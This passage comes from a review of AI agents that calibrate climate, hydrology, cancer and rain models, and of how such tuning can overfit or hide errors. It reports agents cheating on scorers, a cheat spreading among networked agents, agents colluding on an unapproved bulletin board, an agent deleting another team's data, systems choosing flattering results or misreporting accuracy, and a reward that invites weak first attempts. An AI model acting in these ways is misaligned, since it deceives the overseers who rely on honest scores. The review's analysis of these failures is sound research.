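An agent that lowers σ8 to 0.76 and makes the winds negligible matches the small scales almost perfectly, but clustering at the largest scales is about 10 per cent too weak. The score gives less weight to errors at those scales because the simulated box contains few independent samples of them.

Tirapongprasert and Ho reply that this is a true physical degeneracy, in which different parameter values produce the same power spectrum, rather than a limitation of their agent. They are right that no search method could recover the true values from this target alone. But a climate modeller who balances the energy budget with the wrong clouds could offer the same defence. Whether the wrong parameter values matter depends on what the simulation is for. Someone who needs only the power spectrum can use the result safely, but someone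 studying galactic winds would get the wrong winds despite the perfect score.

The setup also influences which wrong answer the agent reaches. The guide recommends σ8 as the main control and advises leaving the total amount of matter fixed. The agent usually changed only two to five of the twelve parameters and left the others at their starting values, whether or not those were correct. The search then stopped at the first score below 1, although each simulation starts from a new random state, which affects the score. History matching would have kept all the settings that fit, showing how weakly the target constrains some parameters.

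The cancer model has a similar problem, with ten parameters and only eight age groups in the target. When the parameters could vary freely, the fitted healing probabilities jumped up and down from one age group to the next, but the simulated cancer rates still followed the target closely. Lesions can last for years, so too much healing at one age can make up for too little at another. The jumps disappeared when people added a clinical rule that healing must not become more likely with age, which the agent could not have learned from the target. The agent needed only one added sentence in its instructions to take account of the rule, and the harness rejected any proposal that broke it.

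Gómez-Guillén and colleagues report testing the calibrated model only against the cancer rates it was tuned to match. The model is meant to compare screening strategies for men with HIV who have sex with men, and the benefit of screening depends partly on how many of the detected lesions would have healed without treatment. Two calibrations could produce the same cancer rates but different numbers of lesions that heal untreated, much as two climate models can reproduce past warming but project different amounts of future warming.

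### Nine language models on four rivers

A study of a river model allows a comparison with a human expert. In *HydroAgent*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to calibrate CREST for four rivers, with basins of 329 to 40,792 square kilometres. CREST calculates river flow from rainfall, and the United States National Weather Service uses it to forecast flash floods. The agents could adjust eleven multipliers for properties such as how much water the soil holds. Each agent had 20 rounds per river and could try up to ten settings per round.

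The measure of success was the Nash–Sutcliffe score:

score = 1 − Σ(observed − simulated)² / Σ(observed − average observed)²

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that predicts the average flow at every hour scores 0. Worse simulations score below 0, with no lower limit. Because the errors are squared, floods dominate the result. For example, if a river has flows of 10, 10, 100 and 20, a simulation that underestimates the flood as 60 but gets everything else right scores 0.72. One that gets the flood right but adds 10 to each of the other flows scores 0.95, although it has 21 per cent too much water in total.

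| Language model | Best score on the smallest river | Rounds used, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.75 | 20 |
| Gemini 3-flash | 0.73 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1-pro | 0.63 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-pro | 0.61 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5-pro | 0.25 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.16 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | −0.19 | 3 |

Several AI models fell short of the expert's score of 0.85, partly because they stopped early. Weaker models also proposed values outside the permitted ranges. Even the best models sometimes recognised what was wrong with the simulated flow but then changed a parameter that had little to do with it. The paper includes one diagnosis in which a model called a fit with a score of 0.22 well calibrated.

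The paper is inconsistent about how close the agents came to the expert overall. The abstract describes the scores in the table as averages over four rivers, but the results section gives them as scores for one. In the main text, Opus 4.7 matches the expert on the largest river, but in an appendix no model scores above 0.70 there. The expert also used an automatic sampling method called DREAM, so the agents were compared with a person using an optimiser. Li and colleagues did not run an optimiser alone, so it is unclear whether the agents did better than an ordinary search would have with the same 200 simulations.

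They also didn't test the calibrated river models on other dates. Each model was fitted to about two months of river flow and scored on the same two months. The four rivers were new to the agent that Li and colleagues trained, so the scores test whether its skill carries over to new places, but not whether the chosen parameters would predict later floods.

The ranking is already out of date. Li and colleagues chose models that were in use in April 2026, and newer ones have come out since, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. A newer model may well not have the fault of stopping after one round.

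### A reward that pays for slow progress

Li and colleagues also trained their own agent, HydroAgent, from a small open model with four billion weights. It first learned to imitate calibrations by GPT-5. Imitation alone made it worse on three of the four rivers. It usually ran one simulation and stopped, and on one river it scored −17.53. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on the simulator and training strengthens whatever earns more reward. At the end of each practice calibration, the agent received

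reward = best score (limited to between −1 and 1) + 0.5 if it reached the target score + 0.02 × evaluations + 0.10 × (improvements − 1)

An improvement is any evaluation that beats the best score so far. Li and colleagues meant the improvement bonus to teach persistence. As it worked, the agent also earned 0.07 each time it validly set the parameters and ran a simulation, plus any rise in its best score.

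The formula also rewards an agent for starting badly. The table compares three invented calibrations of six evaluations each, none of which reaches the target score. It assumes that the rise in the best score is measured from 0.

| | Good first guess | Slow climb | Slow climb to a worse result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in order | 0.70, then no improvement | 0.20, 0.30 … 0.70 | 0.10, 0.20 … 0.60 |
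| Best score | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Six evaluations | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Improvement bonus | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Valid settings and runs | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Rise in best score | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Total reward | 1.94 | 2.44 | 2.24 |

An agent that improves slowly earns more reward than one that starts with a good guess, even if its final calibration is worse. Li and colleagues don't state whether improvement is counted from a fixed value or from the agent's own first score. If it is counted from the first score, the incentive to start badly would be much stronger. An agent that scored −10 and then 0.60 would earn 10.6 for the improvement alone, while an excellent first guess would earn nothing for improvement.

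The published results show no sign that HydroAgent learned to hold back good settings in its first guesses. After training, it ran 12 to 17 simulations per river, about as many as the untrained model, and its best score clearly rose on three of the four rivers. Deliberately holding back good settings would also be hard for a small model that can't identify them in advance. But training could favour cautious first guesses without the agent planning them, because the method compares eight attempts at the same river and reinforces those with higher rewards. Comparing the agent's first scores early and late in training would show whether this happened. Rewarding only the final score would remove the incentive to start cautiously, but it would also remove the encouragement to keep going.

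The gains were modest. The average score over the four rivers rose from −0.14 to 0.20, still far below the expert's score. On the smallest river, the paper gives HydroAgent's score as 0.68 in one place and 0.61 in another, one above and one below the untrained model's 0.65. The error in the size of the flood peak also grew by 163 per cent there, which is a serious fault in a model for flash floods.

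### New rain formulas against retuned old ones

Lamb had agents write new rain-formation schemes, whereas the studies so far kept the equations fixed. Lamb compared the schemes with detailed simulations of individual droplets from 819 starting conditions, keeping 100 of these for the final test. Ten language models each produced ten schemes without human help, and revised each scheme over four rounds using its errors on the training simulations.

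Of these 100 schemes, 19 were more accurate than the best published one, which Seifert and Beheng introduced in 2001. That comparison is unfair to the older scheme, because Seifert and Beheng had fitted its coefficients to a different reference, while the agents had seen examples from the new reference and received feedback on it. Lamb therefore retuned eight of the older scheme's parameters on the same training simulations, and only two of the 100 new schemes, both from Claude Opus 5.5, still beat it.

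| Scheme | Relative error in rain mass | Average percentage error in rain mass | Error in the timing of rain (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seifert and Beheng, as published | 0.26 | 191 | 7.7 |
| Seifert and Beheng, retuned | 0.18 | 47 | 6.0 |
| Best scheme by an agent | 0.16 | 48 | 5.5 |

Most of the apparent progress comes from retuning. The best new scheme lowers the relative error by 0.10 compared with the published one, but retuning alone, with new coefficients in the published equations, lowers it by 0.08. The new scheme and the retuned one have practically equal percentage errors. Without the retuned baseline, a reader would have credited the whole improvement to the agents' equations. Hourdin and colleagues' strict standard for new formulas guards against the same mistake.

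The remaining advantage is small, and picking the best of 100 schemes by their scores on the final test makes it look slightly larger than it is. The winning scheme is a modified version of Seifert and Beheng's that keeps their formula for how the first raindrops form and changes the corrections for the later stages. This is still a real achievement for a system working unattended, and all the unattended experiments together would cost only about $117 at list prices. Human guidance did not guarantee a better result. An expert spent about 22 hours helping an agent develop a neural-network scheme that was less accurate than several of the older schemes.

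### From one process to a whole model

Lamb tested the schemes in a closed box where droplets only collide. In a climate model, air also rises and cools, new droplets form, rain evaporates as it falls, and clouds reflect sunlight. A scheme that forms rain slightly too early in a climate model leaves less water in the clouds, which lets in more sunlight and changes the conditions in which the next clouds form. The box test can't show these effects because it includes only collisions.

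Another difficulty is that cloud water varies within a climate model's grid cell. In both Seifert and Beheng's scheme and the agent's, the rate at which the first raindrops form is proportional to the fourth power of the cloud's water content, for a fixed number of droplets. If half of a grid cell contains twice the average amount of water and the other half none, the cell's true rate is ½ × 2⁴ = 8 times the rate the formula gives for the average water content. A climate model therefore needs a correction for this unevenness, and the correction has its own uncertain parameters. Once modellers have tuned those parameters, a scheme that performs better than another in a uniform box could perform worse in the climate model.

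The test conditions were also limited. The 100 final simulations came from the same grid of starting conditions as the training simulations, with average droplet radii of 9 to 15 micrometres and 0.2 to 2 grams of water per cubic metre. A coupled model will sometimes go outside these ranges, particularly in a warmer or more polluted climate.

Coupling can have a large effect. In the Japanese model MIROC5.2, a more realistic rain formula nearly tripled the aerosol cooling. Even the most accurate scheme available from an agent could likewise expose errors that the old formula had been offsetting. Lamb proposes testing such schemes in stages, from a single column of air up to a coupled model.

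## Which tuning failures grow worse when agents do the work at scale?

Four tuning failures are likely to grow worse when agents do more of the work. A longer search is more likely to end on a setting that fits by chance, and an agent may cheat to reach the target. An agent that can edit code has more ways to make errors cancel, and centres that use similar agents may end up with models that are too alike. Researchers have directly observed agents picking flattering results and cheating on automatic checks, though in tasks other than climate tuning. The evidence that models will become too alike is less direct. Agents could also improve tuning, because their labour is cheap and they could run checks that modellers now skip.

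### More trials, luckier winners

A search that tries more settings finds a higher score, and part of the gain is luck. Let

score = skill + error

where skill is how good a setting really is, and error is everything else that moves the score, such as a year of unusual weather or two faults that happen to cancel. Suppose that skill and error are independent and that each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Because they have the same spread, each supplies half of the winner's lead over an average setting. The best of 10 settings then scores about 2.2 on average, and 1.1 of that is error. The best of 10,000 scores 5.4, and 2.7 of that is error.

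In this case, the longer search raises the model's true skill just as fast as it raises the modeller's overestimate of that skill, so the search is still worthwhile.

Towards the end of tuning, choosing the top-scoring setting gains less skill, because the remaining settings are all fairly good and differ little in skill. If skill varies only a third as much as error, it accounts for just a tenth of the top scorer's lead over the average. The top scorer among 10,000 settings is then about 4.1 error standard deviations above the average, but only 0.4 of that is skill.

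More trials can even make the chosen model worse. This happens when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose one setting in a thousand has a hidden fault that adds 10 points to its score, and everything else is the same as in the first example.

| Settings tried | Winner's score, no hidden faults | Winner's skill, no hidden faults | Winner's score, rare faults | Winner's skill, rare faults |
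|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 12.1 | 1.1 |

A search through 10,000 settings finds about ten with faults that raise their scores, while a search through 10 rarely finds any. The winner of the longer search is the best of those ten faulty settings, so it has no more skill than the winner of the shorter search. If rarer faults add even more points, each extension of the search finds a bigger fault, and the winner's skill falls back towards the average. This is a severe form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

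These results come from arithmetic, and whether errors in climate tuning have heavy tails is an open question. There is some reason to suspect they do, because regional errors of any size can cancel in a global mean. Limits on the parameters help by capping the size of these errors.

*SciExam for ENSO* offers some direct evidence of selection among climate models that agents built. The harness saved each agent's El Niño model every five minutes during a six-hour run, and the saved versions were scored on hidden tests. Six of the twelve agent systems beat a published model with their final versions, and eight did with their best saved versions. Some of the abandoned versions may really have been better, because the agents kept trying new structures until late in the run. But choosing the highest of up to 72 scores afterwards also favors versions that scored well partly by luck.

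### Errors that more runs cannot remove

Some of the error in a score comes from the model's random weather. A modeller can reduce this error by averaging runs that start from slightly different conditions, and averaging a hundred runs reduces it tenfold. Averaging does not reduce errors in the observations, because the modeller compares every run with the same observations.

Suppose the Earth really absorbs 243 watts per square metre of sunlight, but the satellite record gives 240. An agent with ten runs might finish at 241.5, and an agent with 10,000 runs at 240.01. The longer search ends much closer to the record but further from the true value. An error of 3 watts is quite possible, since modellers usually assume an uncertainty of about 4. Hourdin and colleagues note that this figure is itself a stand-in, because no true error bars exist for these measurements.

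Matching past warming has a similar limit. According to Hourdin and colleagues, natural variability typically changes a century's warming by 0.1 kelvin in either direction, and there is only one observed twentieth century to compare with. A model therefore does not need to match the record more closely than 0.1 kelvin. But an agent that ran a hundred historical simulations for each setting could distinguish two settings whose average warming differed by 0.05 kelvin. It would then have a reason to prefer the one nearer the record, although the difference does not show which setting is right.

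### Cheating on the score

An agent games the target when it raises the measured score in a way that does not serve the measurement's purpose. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, a user asked for more space in a shared store of software files, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using.

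| Language model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for individual models are imprecise; the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too wide to be chance, so a centre's choice of language model matters a great deal.

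Results on these tasks are evidence about calibration by analogy. As in calibration, the agent works through many steps with tools and can reach a goal by a route that the user would reject. But Gray Swan looks for loopholes in everyday jobs, whereas a calibration harness like the one in the cancer study leaves the agent little to exploit, because the agent can only propose numbers within fixed ranges. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, so outsiders cannot check how closely any of them resembles scientific work.

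A low cheating rate also would not protect a climate model from compensating errors. An agent that brightens the clouds to offset sea ice that is too dark breaks no rule, because it changes only what the modeller allowed it to change. The best AI model in the table could do this in every run and still have a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent.

Even a low rate of cheating matters when an agent makes many attempts. If an agent cheats in 0.8 per cent of attempts, independently, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 attempts is 55 per cent. At 4.1 per cent, the chance is over 98 per cent. When a batch contains a cheat, a harness that keeps only the highest score is likely to keep it, just as the long search in the earlier table ends on a hidden fault.

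Other benchmarks include shortcuts that look more like those in calibration. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents sequences of tool tasks in which they can skip a verification step, infer the answer from stray information about the task, or tamper with the functions that evaluate them. An agent calibrating a climate model could similarly skip the ten-year run meant to confirm a result from a one-year run.

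NIST, the United States standards institute, describes another route it calls solution contamination, in which an agent solves a test using information it was not supposed to have. This is a greater problem for testing agents than for tuning climate models. An agent that looks up published parameter values for a river would spoil a benchmark, but a modeller might find those values useful.

Counts of cheating are probably too low. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses another language model to look for cheating in the agents' reasoning and actions, and treats its counts as lower bounds because that model misses some cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests took forbidden shortcuts.

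### How a cheat spreads

Many agents working together can behave worse than the same agents working alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told agents that anything passing the visible tests would count, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record contained any example of cheating. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated too.

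Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

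The experiments are relevant to calibration, though they did not involve it, because calibration agents commonly read the history of earlier attempts. The agent in the cancer study read the full history before each proposal. If a centre let many agents share such a history, and one of them found that leaving out a region with awkward data lowered the error, the others could adopt the trick even after a modeller had caught it. Vaid concludes that catching a cheat is not enough once other agents have seen it. A harness could remove rejected cheats from what the agents read but keep them in the record for people.

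Faisal recounts a similar case outside an experiment. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

### Flattering results without deceit

An agent can also bias a result by choosing what to measure or report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested this with two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. They invented a puzzle in which a program has to learn a hidden rule about coloured shapes, so that neither system could have learned the answers in training.

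In one test, the systems had to choose four of twenty data sets that ranged from easy to hard. They could see only coded names and the best previous score on each. The AI Scientist v2 made 47 per cent of its choices from the easiest fifth. Without the previous scores, that share was 18 per cent, about what chance would give. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy data, but it chose the first four data sets on the list in 82 per cent of runs, although the order was random.

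The same could happen if a climate centre let an agent choose its tuning targets. An agent that knew how well earlier models had done might choose the global energy balance over rainfall in the Sahel, and an agent like Agent Laboratory might choose whatever the modeller listed first.

Luo and colleagues also gave the two systems a choice of two equally valid measures of accuracy, and added errors to the data so that results looked better on one than on the other. They found no sign that either system deliberately reported the more favourable measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure came first in its instructions, and The AI Scientist v2 often reported another measure that nobody had requested. These careless choices are less worrying than a consistent bias, but a centre would still have trouble comparing models if the agents tuning them had used different measures.

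The systems showed the clearest bias when choosing among their own experiments. Machine-learning researchers train a method on one part of the data, compare versions on a second, the validation set, and keep a third, the test set, for a single final check. The team took five finished experiments that ranked the same way on all three parts. It then reversed the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and asked each system to pick the most promising one.

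| System | Experiment it picked | Original results | Test results reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems let test results influence their choice, and The AI Scientist v2 picked the weakest experiment about half the time when that experiment had the best-looking test result. The design is as much at fault as the language models, because both systems show test results to the component that chooses. A climate centre can avoid this problem by withholding those results from that component.

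This is direct evidence that automated research systems select favourable results, and Luo and colleagues point out that such systems can try many more candidates than a person. But the study covers only two systems, which ran on language models that are now well over a year old. Newer models may choose more carefully.

### More ways to cancel an error

A tuner who can move only ten parameters within fixed ranges sometimes fails to reach a target, and that failure is useful information. Hourdin and colleagues treat a parameter that has to leave its acceptable range as a sign that the equations need another look. An agent with permission to change more of the model can reach the target in other ways, without producing this sign.

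In the earlier example, a model's dark sea ice absorbs 3 watts per square metre too much. The table lists hypothetical ways an agent could correct the global total without correcting the ice.

| What the agent may change | How it could remove the excess | What would expose the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud parameters within fixed ranges | Brighten clouds over the whole planet | The ranges may be too narrow to remove all 3 watts |
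| Equations | Add a term that brightens clouds over cold water | Tests of single cloud processes |
| Forcing data | Add more reflective aerosol | Comparison with emission records |
| Diagnostics | Leave the polar regions out of the average | Somebody reading the diagnostic code |

The number of possible compensations also grows faster than the number of parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs in which one could offset the other. The NASA modellers varied 45 parameters in their emulator, and those form 990 pairs. If an agent can write new equations, the number of possible compensations has no fixed limit.

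No study has yet compared the same agent on the same climate model with narrow and wide permissions, so there is no direct evidence that wider permissions cause more compensating errors. But there is direct evidence that agents use wide permissions in ways their users did not intend. Luo and colleagues gave two agent systems data with 20 or 30 per cent of the examples deliberately mislabelled, so a sound method should score no more than about 80 or 70 per cent. In 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent accuracy three times and 97 per cent once. In these and other runs, it had used only part of the data or made up new data, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. It had not looked at the test answers. The team suspects that the system's internal feedback favoured shortcuts to a high score.

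A milder case occurred in the El Niño benchmark. In a single trial with access to outside data, the top agent system calibrated its model to an index that forecasters use instead of the observations it was supposed to match, and its score fell. The agents also left unnecessary terms in their equations. *SciExam for ENSO* tested this after the runs by removing groups of terms from each model and refitting the rest. Claude Fable 5.1's model scored 0.542 without any nonlinear terms in its deterministic part, up from 0.515 with them. Surplus terms like these create more ways for later tuning to hide an error.

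Each agent in the benchmark wrote its own diagnostics, but the harness locked them before the agent began to build its model, so that the agent could not adjust its criteria to suit its results.

### Similar agents, similar models

Disagreement between climate models is one of the few indications of how uncertain their projections are. Hourdin and colleagues consider it essential to keep tens of models and not to overtune them. They warn that if the field settled on one combination of tuning targets, the models would agree more closely, which would hide the uncertainty without reducing it.

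Suppose that the plausible ways to build and tune a climate model lead to sensitivities with a standard deviation of 0.8 kelvin. If twenty centres choose independently, their models will show about that spread. If their choices have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all rely on similar agents, the expected spread falls to

0.8 × √(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.57 kelvin

Readers would see the range shrink by almost 30 per cent, although nobody had learned anything new about the climate.

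Climate modellers disagree about what to tune their models to match. In the survey by Hourdin and colleagues, 35 per cent of modellers rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive in developing a model, while 30 per cent would not consider it at all. This disagreement makes the models harder to compare, but it also means they are not all fitted to the same record. An agent with a standard list of targets could lead modellers to tune to the same ones without anyone having decided that they should.

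It is unknown whether different language models would tune a climate model in the same way. The best available evidence concerns exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Using agents from several suppliers may therefore add less variety than it seems to, and the problem could grow as the models improve.

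*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger agreement in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Part of this correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, because an event that nobody could foresee pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. On questions with equally likely outcomes, two forecasters who guessed independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3, would also have errors with a correlation of about 0.74. Kim and colleagues' measure is better evidence of shared mistakes, because each of their questions has a known right answer and several wrong ones.

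Shared mistakes also make agents worse at checking each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used a language model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. In a climate centre, an agent that treats a certain cloud bias as normal would also pass another agent's model with that bias.

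Climate models already have some formulas in common. Hourdin and colleagues compared ice-crystal fall speeds in four model versions, all of which use a formula that Heymsfield and Donner published in 1990. If the formula is wrong, all four share the error, and each modelling centre may hide it with its own scaling factor. Agents could increase this overlap by copying existing models. The agents that wrote legoESM used existing reference models as targets, so its agreement with those models does not independently confirm them.

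The El Niño benchmark gives some evidence to the contrary. Scientists disagree about why warm events in the eastern Pacific tend to be stronger than cold ones. Some attribute the difference to nonlinear interactions between the ocean and the atmosphere, others to random disturbances whose strength depends on the state of the ocean. The task description mentioned neither explanation, yet the nine best agent-built models were split between them. Claude Fable 5.1's model relies on the random disturbances, and GPT-6 Astra's on a nonlinear temperature feedback. Different agents can evidently reach different explanations from the same data. But the benchmark deliberately used many AI systems, and a field that relied on one or two could lose this variety.

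### Slow models and cheap labour

Full climate models run too slowly for the longest searches. Hourdin and colleagues write that centres usually have one to a few years between model releases, and that computing power limits even the best-equipped centres. If a coupled test takes a week and a centre can run ten at once, two years allow about 1,000 tests, however quickly an agent proposes new settings. The IPSL team ran 2,400 simulations, mostly shorter ones, without any agents. In the bell-curve example, the luck in the winner's score is about 2.5 after 2,400 trials and 2.6 after twice as many, so handing the coupled model to an agent would add little to that luck.

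The extra trials will probably go into faster tests instead, such as simulations of a single column of air, one-year atmosphere runs and emulators, where lucky results and hidden faults can accumulate. The setting that scores best among 100,000 emulator predictions may rank first because of the emulator's errors, and a few runs of the full model would be enough to reveal this.

Agents could also reduce the failures of tuning, because many of the known remedies need more labour than modelling centres can spare. Hourdin and colleagues recommend that each centre publish two or more versions of its model that differ only in their tuning. The modellers would change a parameter that affects climate sensitivity, keeping both within plausible limits, and retune everything else to the same targets. Each extra version requires another round of tuning, which an agent could do while the modellers work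 on something else. An agent could also retune an old formula before comparing it with a new one. That step removed most of the apparent gain from the agents' rain schemes.

They also recommend tuning with nudged simulations, in which modellers keep pulling the simulated winds, and sometimes the temperature and humidity, towards the observed weather. The model then has the same storms as the real atmosphere, so modellers can compare its clouds with observations day by day. Because the winds are nearly right, an error in the clouds points to the cloud formulas rather than a misplaced storm. These runs can be short, but someone has to examine thousands of daily comparisons from every region, which suits an agent much better than a modeller who would tire.

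Pantiukhin and colleagues' study provides direct evidence that agents can support this kind of checking. Its climate checks showed that results had worsened regionally even though the global score had improved.

Whether agents improve tuning by running more trials depends largely on which results the harness keeps. If it keeps only the best score, more trials make that score more likely to owe something to luck. Keeping every setting that passes a fixed set of tests would instead give a fuller picture of the range of plausible models as trials accumulate, and the luck of any single one would matter less. Modellers would still have to check that the settings differ in substance, because an agent told to deliver five alternative tunings could deliver five sets of parameter values that all produce the same wrong clouds.

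## Can withheld data still test a model that an agent has tuned?

Withheld data can still test a tuned model, but hiding the files is not enough if the tuner already knows what is in them. Climate modellers have long faced this problem with the record of twentieth-century warming. In the survey by Hourdin and colleagues, about eight of the 23 respondents gave the record great weight in developing a model, and about seven would not consider it. Modellers who leave it out of tuning want to keep it as an independent test, while those who use it think it is too valuable to ignore. Only 21 per cent of the centres adjusted parameters in simulations of the twentieth century, but the record can influence a model in other ways.

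### Why a known result is hard to keep out

Every modeller knows roughly how much the planet has warmed. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2015), in *Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model*, argue that some tuning towards that figure is practically unavoidable, so modellers might as well do it openly, as their institute did with MPI-ESM1.2. Hourdin and colleagues add that even developers who say they don't tune to past warming can hardly be sure, because many choices in a model come from earlier versions.

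Checking for mistakes can have the same effect as tuning. In their replies to the reviewers of *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers*, Schmidt and colleagues explain that modellers monitor many results during development. If one leaves its expected range, they look for a programming error or a side effect of a recent change. This is sensible, but errors that make a result look wrong then get more attention than errors that make it look right.

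Suppose 100 versions of a model each contain one serious error, and the simulated warming looks wrong in 60 of them. The team finds 90 per cent of the errors in those 60 versions, but only 20 per cent in the 40 where the warming looks right. That leaves 38 faulty versions, of which 6 look wrong and 32 look right. The share of faulty versions that look right has risen from 40 to 84 per cent without anyone tuning a parameter.

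Schmidt and colleagues say they know of no case in which one of the six centres discarded a workable version because of its climate sensitivity. RealClimate (2016), a blog by climate scientists, also disputes an article's claim that modellers had calibrated nearly every model precisely to the twentieth-century record. The CMIP5 models warmed by 0.25 to 1.17 degrees Celsius over the century, much too wide a range for precise tuning. But some centres could have tuned closely to the record, and others could have rejected only the worst results.

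### Can the same data tune a model and confirm it?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change stated in its 2013 report that modellers cannot evaluate a model on the quantities they tuned it to match, and that closely related quantities provide only weak tests. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, call this the intuitive position and think it is too simple.

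Their main argument comes from *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013). It uses Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence supports one model over another if the evidence was more probable under that model. For a model with adjustable parameters, this probability is an average over all the possible settings:

P(evidence | model) = Σ P(evidence | setting) × P(setting | model)

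The last term is how plausible each setting was before anyone looked at the evidence. The same evidence can therefore show both which settings are best and which model is better.

Three invented models warm by 0.5, 0.67 and 0.3 kelvin for each watt per square metre of forcing. Greenhouse gases contribute 2.4 watts per square metre, and the tuner may choose one of four values for the aerosol forcing. The observed warming is 0.85 kelvin, and a result within 0.1 kelvin of that counts as a match.

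| Aerosol forcing (W/m²) | Plausibility from other evidence | Warming in A (K) | Warming in B (K) | Warming in C (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 30% | 1.05 | 1.40 | 0.63 |
| −0.7 | 40% | **0.85** | 1.13 | 0.51 |
| −1.1 | 20% | 0.65 | **0.87** | 0.39 |
| −1.5 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

Model A matches the record only with an aerosol forcing of −0.7, which had a plausibility of 40 per cent, and B only with −1.1, which had 20 per cent. The record therefore supports A over B by two to one, even though the tuner used it to choose the forcing in both. It also rules out C, which cannot match it at any permitted value. Anyone who holds the strict position would ignore this information.

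Suppose the developers of C now add a correction that shifts the warming by any amount between −1 and +1 kelvin, all equally likely. At each aerosol value, a tenth of the possible corrections produce a match, so the evidence has a probability of 10 per cent under C, compared with 40 per cent under A, and still favours A. But someone who sees only the finished models would find that all three match the record, and couldn't tell that C needed an arbitrary correction.

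The Bayesian argument therefore works only for people who know what the tuner could have changed and how plausible each change was. In *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, Frisch (2014) argues that when people don't know this, a successful prediction can count for more than a fit achieved by tuning, because it is evidence of good features of the model that are hard to detect otherwise. In the example, suppose A is right and the total forcing later doubles from 1.7 to 3.4 watts per square metre. A correctly predicts a warming of 1.70 kelvin, while C, with its correction of 0.34 kelvin, predicts only 1.36.

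Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different situations. When an agent chooses among a few listed values, the situation is close to the one Steele and Werndl describe. When an agent can rewrite equations, nobody can list everything it might have tried, so correctly predicting data it hasn't used becomes much more valuable.

Steele and Werndl also warn against counting old evidence twice. If the plausibilities in the table came from studies that had already used the observed warming, counting the match again could turn odds of two to one into four to one. They recommend working out how plausible each value would have been without that evidence, rather than setting aside separate data.

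One compromise, discussed in the 2016 paper, is cross-validation. The modeller leaves out one observation, tunes to the rest, predicts the missing one, and repeats this for every observation. The method tests predictions and still uses all the data for tuning. But it assumes that the observations are independent, and climate observations from neighbouring years are not, so predicting 1990 is a weak test for a model tuned to 1989 and 1991.

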